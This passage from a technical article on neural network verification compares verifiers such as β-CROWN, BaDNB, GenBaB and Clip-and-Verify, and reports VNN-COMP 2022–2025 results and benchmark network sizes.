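| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| BaDNB, filtered smart branching | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

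When both verifiers used filtered smart branching, β-CROWN was 2.6 times as fast as BaDNB on Base, 2.1 times on Wide and 1.8 times on Deep. Hardware may explain much of the speed difference. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an Nvidia RTX 3090 but took BaDNB's times from its paper, for which De Palma and colleagues had used an older and much slower Titan Xp.

The number of subproblems is a better guide on Deep, where neither verifier timed out. β-CROWN needed an average of 41 and BaDNB 368, so β-CROWN's bounds must have been considerably tighter there. On Base, β-CROWN visited more than five times as many subproblems as BaDNB in less than half the time, so its lead on that network came from processing subproblems faster, partly because it ran on a newer GPU.

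Wang and colleagues write that in most settings the extra computation needed for the Oxford group's tighter relaxation offset its benefits. In their table, Active Set, which uses that relaxation, outperformed Oxford's triangle-based solver on all three networks when both used BaBSR. But β-CROWN with BaBSR was faster than Active Set on all three, even though it used the looser relaxation.

Wang and colleagues also stopped β-CROWN early and compared it with semidefinite programming, a tighter but much slower kind of relaxation. On one adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, the semidefinite method proved 43.4% of the images robust and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust and took 21 seconds per image. Fast branching thus overcame the convex barrier more effectively than a tighter relaxation did. Attacks failed on 76.5% of the images, 6 percentage points more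 than β-CROWN proved robust. This gap was wider on a larger CIFAR-10 network, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% robust and attacks failed on 65%.

### Activation functions other than the ReLU

GenBaB, from the 2024 paper that introduced the BBPS branching rule, extends α,β-CROWN's branching to other nonlinear functions. The verifier cuts a neuron's input range into parts and fits new upper and lower lines to each. Suppose a network computes x² for x between −1 and 1. The best upper line is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at x = 0. After a cut at 0, the upper line for the positive half is x, which is too high by at most ¼.

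Each further halving divides this error by four but never removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one cut. Wang and colleagues had already noted that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such functions. A verifier may still need only a few cuts to prove a property that holds by a wide margin, but it could need very many for one that only just holds.

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the team added GenBaB for the 2024 competition. GenBaB matters most for two kinds of test problem. The first uses small vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the attention mechanism used in language models. The second, ml4acopf, checks whether a network's plans for an electricity grid satisfy physical constraints that contain squares, sines and cosines.

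### Clip-and-Verify

The team's main addition in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. It uses linear inequalities the verifier already has from bounding and splitting.

On the two-ReLU running example, clipping has the same effect as the tightening in Ehlers's Planet. The backward pass gives y ≥ −x₁ − 4, so a counterexample to y > −5 must have x₁ ≥ 1. The verifier clips x₁ to this range, and a second backward pass proves the property without a split. Planet needs linear programs for this tightening, whereas Clip-and-Verify gets its inequalities from fast GPU bounds.

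Clipping helps most when the search is large. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand lists results for several versions on two competition benchmarks. Its *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* covers problems about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system returns to a stable state. Its *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* covers networks used in databases and video streaming.

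| Version | Lyapunov, time | Lyapunov, subproblems | nn4sys, time | nn4sys, subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 115 s | 142 million | 1,581 s | 4.4 million |
| Relaxed clipping | 99 s | 92 million | 1,194 s | 2.7 million |
| Complete clipping | 84 s | 5.3 million | 2,846 s | 2.1 million |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the Lyapunov benchmark but cut the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. All versions verified 40 properties on the Lyapunov benchmark and 194 on nn4sys, so clipping verified no additional properties on either. The team reports that clipping reduced both problem size and time by more than 50% on another set of Lyapunov functions.

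### The competitions from 2022 to 2025

α,β-CROWN's wins do not mean that it was best at everything. In the fully connected category of the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive, and each solved many problems that the other did not, as König's chapter *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports.

In 2024, eight teams entered a competition with 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks. At least half of the participants had voted to include each regular benchmark. PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum came second, third and fourth, all without using a GPU. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, passes zonotopes through the network and splits inputs or ReLUs when the result is too loose. nnenum uses star sets, which describe the possible values of a layer with linear inequalities and can represent a ReLU network exactly.

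NeuralSAT, the GPU verifier that learns clauses, came last in 2024 and second in 2025. The scoring makes such jumps easier to understand. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a single bug can give a low rank to a verifier that searches well. Speed no longer earns extra points.

In 2025, eight teams submitted verifiers for 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and one withdrew during the evaluation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives these results for the regular track:

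| Verifier | Main method | Hardware | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch-and-bound | GPU | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds, clause learning | GPU | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | CPU | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes in batches | GPU | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | mainly star sets | GPU | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
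| nnenum | star sets | CPU | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | sampling | CPU | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The organisers conclude that the best verifiers seem to be converging on linear bounds, branch-and-bound and GPUs. The top two verifiers support this. CORA also splits inputs and neurons in large GPU batches, though its bounds come from zonotopes. PyRAT came third without a GPU, which shows that such a verifier can still compete when the organisers give every team machines of equal cost. PyRAT's machine had 64 virtual processors. α,β-CROWN still uses the integer-programming solver Gurobi on some smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

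SobolBox's total includes answers it did not prove, because it samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers normally count such an answer as wrong only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. In 2025, they found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding errors. When they rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 382 more of SobolBox's answers as wrong, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to 1,600, the maximum.

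The best verifier on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many problems it leaves unsolved, so α,β-CROWN's maximum score does not mean it solved every problem. It solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, 138 more than NeuralSAT.

The next competition was due in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026, under procedures similar to those of the previous two years (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). The organisers published their 2024 and 2025 reports in the December after each event, so the 2026 report would normally appear at the end of the year.

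### The size of network a verifier can handle

The 2025 benchmarks show what researchers now attempt, though not how much of each set the verifiers solved.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | correct aircraft advice |
| cersyve | fully connected | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | safe control from every state |
| safeNLP | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | correct label for reworded sentences |
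| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | robust label |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | robust label |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | robust label |
| TLL | fully connected | up to 67 million | 2 | output above or below a limit |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | robust label |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest TLL networks have almost a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but only two inputs vary. VGGNet16 is a full-size classifier for ImageNet photographs, yet some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The number of ambiguous ReLUs matters more. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more ambiguous ReLUs, which makes the same properties harder to prove. It includes rewritten versions of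 Oxford's oval21 problems.

Complete verification over wide input ranges is now practical for small fully connected networks with a few inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu. MATLAB has included an interface to α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates it on those networks. Verifiers can also handle image classifiers with several million parameters, but mostly for small changes to individual images and on networks trained to be easier to verify. The developers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark used CROWN bounds in training, then removed most of the problems that CROWN could prove without branching. Each remaining problem has a 100-second time limit.

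Transformers are much harder to verify. Those in the ViT set have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. In the safeNLP problems, a separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The proof covers a box of such lists around the reworded versions of a sentence, but not the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box.

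Proofs on larger networks also depend on more complicated software. In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers found that Marabou had given wrong answers on vision transformers because the Gurobi solver reported no counterexample where one was expected. The team's SoundnessBench, part of the 2025 competition, tests for such errors using only false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.
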